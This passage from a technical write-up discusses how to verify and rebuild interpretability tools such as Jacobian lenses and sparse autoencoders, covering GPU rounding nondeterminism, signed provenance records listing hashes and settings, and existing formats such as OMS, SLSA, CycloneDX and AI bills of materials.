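The probe's results differed little between the 16-bit model and the four-bit file. Schwarz does not attribute the differences to compression alone, because the study could not confirm that both came from the same revision of the weights. The commit fully identified the 16-bit model and the hashes fully identified the four-bit file, but no record connected the two.

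The uncertainty has little effect on the study's main findings, which come from 16-bit models. The two files may well share the same weights, since many commits to a model repository change only its documentation. A researcher could test this by compressing the known 16-bit revision with the same recipe. A match would confirm it, but a mismatch could result from a wrong compiler setting. A signed record containing the source's hash would be simpler. It would not remove the other differences between the two versions, which ran on different software and had separate probes.

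### Could anyone rebuild a lens or an autoencoder?

The calibration data in Liu and Tsai's study is the closest available comparison, because it also comes from running a model on text and collecting statistics. They recomputed a calibration file from the same model and text. All 186 entries had the right token counts, but none of the importance values matched exactly, typically differing by about 0.005%. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the compressed model, so anyone who wants an exact rebuild needs the original calibration file.

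A Jacobian lens is a similar average, but of derivatives instead of importance values. A correct rebuild would probably have slightly different bytes but almost the same numbers. A lens from the wrong model or layer should differ far more, so comparing the matrices with a small tolerance would be a useful test.

Tuned lenses and SAEs are harder to rebuild because they require training. Rounding differences like those in Li's Pythia retraining can arise even between two runs on the same GPU, because GPUs often add numbers in a different order each time. As these differences accumulate, they could change which features a trained SAE contains. If a third party retrained one and got different bytes, that alone would not be evidence of misconduct by the publisher.

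Publishers can make these tools easier to check by training with settings that force the GPU to give the same result every time. This is slower but practical for an SAE small enough for one GPU. The third party would probably need the same type of GPU and software versions. Alternatively, publishers can train the SAE twice with identical settings and report how much the results differ, so that others can judge whether their own rebuild is close enough. Using that difference as a tolerance would expose most honest mistakes, but Liu and Tsai's targeted edit shows that a careful attacker might stay within it.

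The steps after training are easier to repeat exactly. If a publisher releases the original trained SAE and the conversion script, anyone can rerun the conversion. Changing the file format should leave the weights identical. Folding the decoder bias into the encoder bias sums many products, and rounding can differ between environments, so repeating that step exactly may require a record of the software and hardware used.

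### What a signed record should contain

Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a record of the source weights' hash, the recipe, the calibration data, the build environment and the remaining parts, such as the tokenizer. A similar record for an SAE or lens could contain the following:

| Entry | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| Hash of every released file | Damaged or replaced download |
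| Model's commit and a tensor hash of the weights in memory | Tool trained on another model, step or version |
| Hook point, weight processing and treatment of the first token | Tool applied to the wrong activations |
| Dataset revision and a hash of the tokens in the order used | Wrong text or wrong order |
| Commit of the training code, all settings and the random seed | Undocumented change of method |
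| Library versions, number type and GPU model | Rebuild that fails for no visible reason |
| Every change made after training | Scaling or bias subtraction applied twice |
| Test scores, and the strengths of several features on a short text | Faulty conversion or shuffled features |

The training script should write this record from the model it has loaded. If researchers fill it in by hand, they may name the wrong model, and signing the record won't correct the error. Among the Jacobian lenses on the Hub, ajaxdavis's comes closest to this standard.

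### Existing formats

Several existing formats could hold part of such a record. The comparison below draws largely on Liu and Tsai's review.

| Format | What it records | What is missing for an SAE or lens |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | File names and hashes under one signature | Source model, data and settings |
| in-toto and SLSA | Signed statements about a build, with general fields for inputs and settings | Agreement on which details are compulsory |
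| CycloneDX ML-BOM | An inventory of models and datasets | A required record of the exact build environment |
| Draft on AI model lifecycles, submitted to the internet standards body IETF | Hashes of the source weights, the compressed model and the compression tool, with error limits for each layer | Training text, and enough detail to recreate the environment |
| Hub model card | Whatever the publisher writes | Any guarantee of completeness |

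The IETF draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. Its hash of the compression tool identifies the exact program, but someone with a different type of computer could not use the hash to build an equivalent program.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* shows that an OMS signature contains the manifest as an in-toto statement. The most practical choice for interpretability researchers is therefore probably to sign the files with OMS and record their history in a second signed statement, in the SLSA style. The field would still need to agree on which entries to require.

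An inventory such as CycloneDX's is often called an AI *bill of materials*. It can cover hardware and governance as well as models and data, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, and software can read it more reliably than a model card. But its quality depends on what the publisher has written down. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these inventories from public Hub repositories and found an average completeness score of 54 out of 100. The part drawn from model-card documentation was the weakest, with an average of 20% of its fields filled in. Even a full score would not mean the entries were true, since a dataset field naming the wrong version of the Pile would still count as complete.
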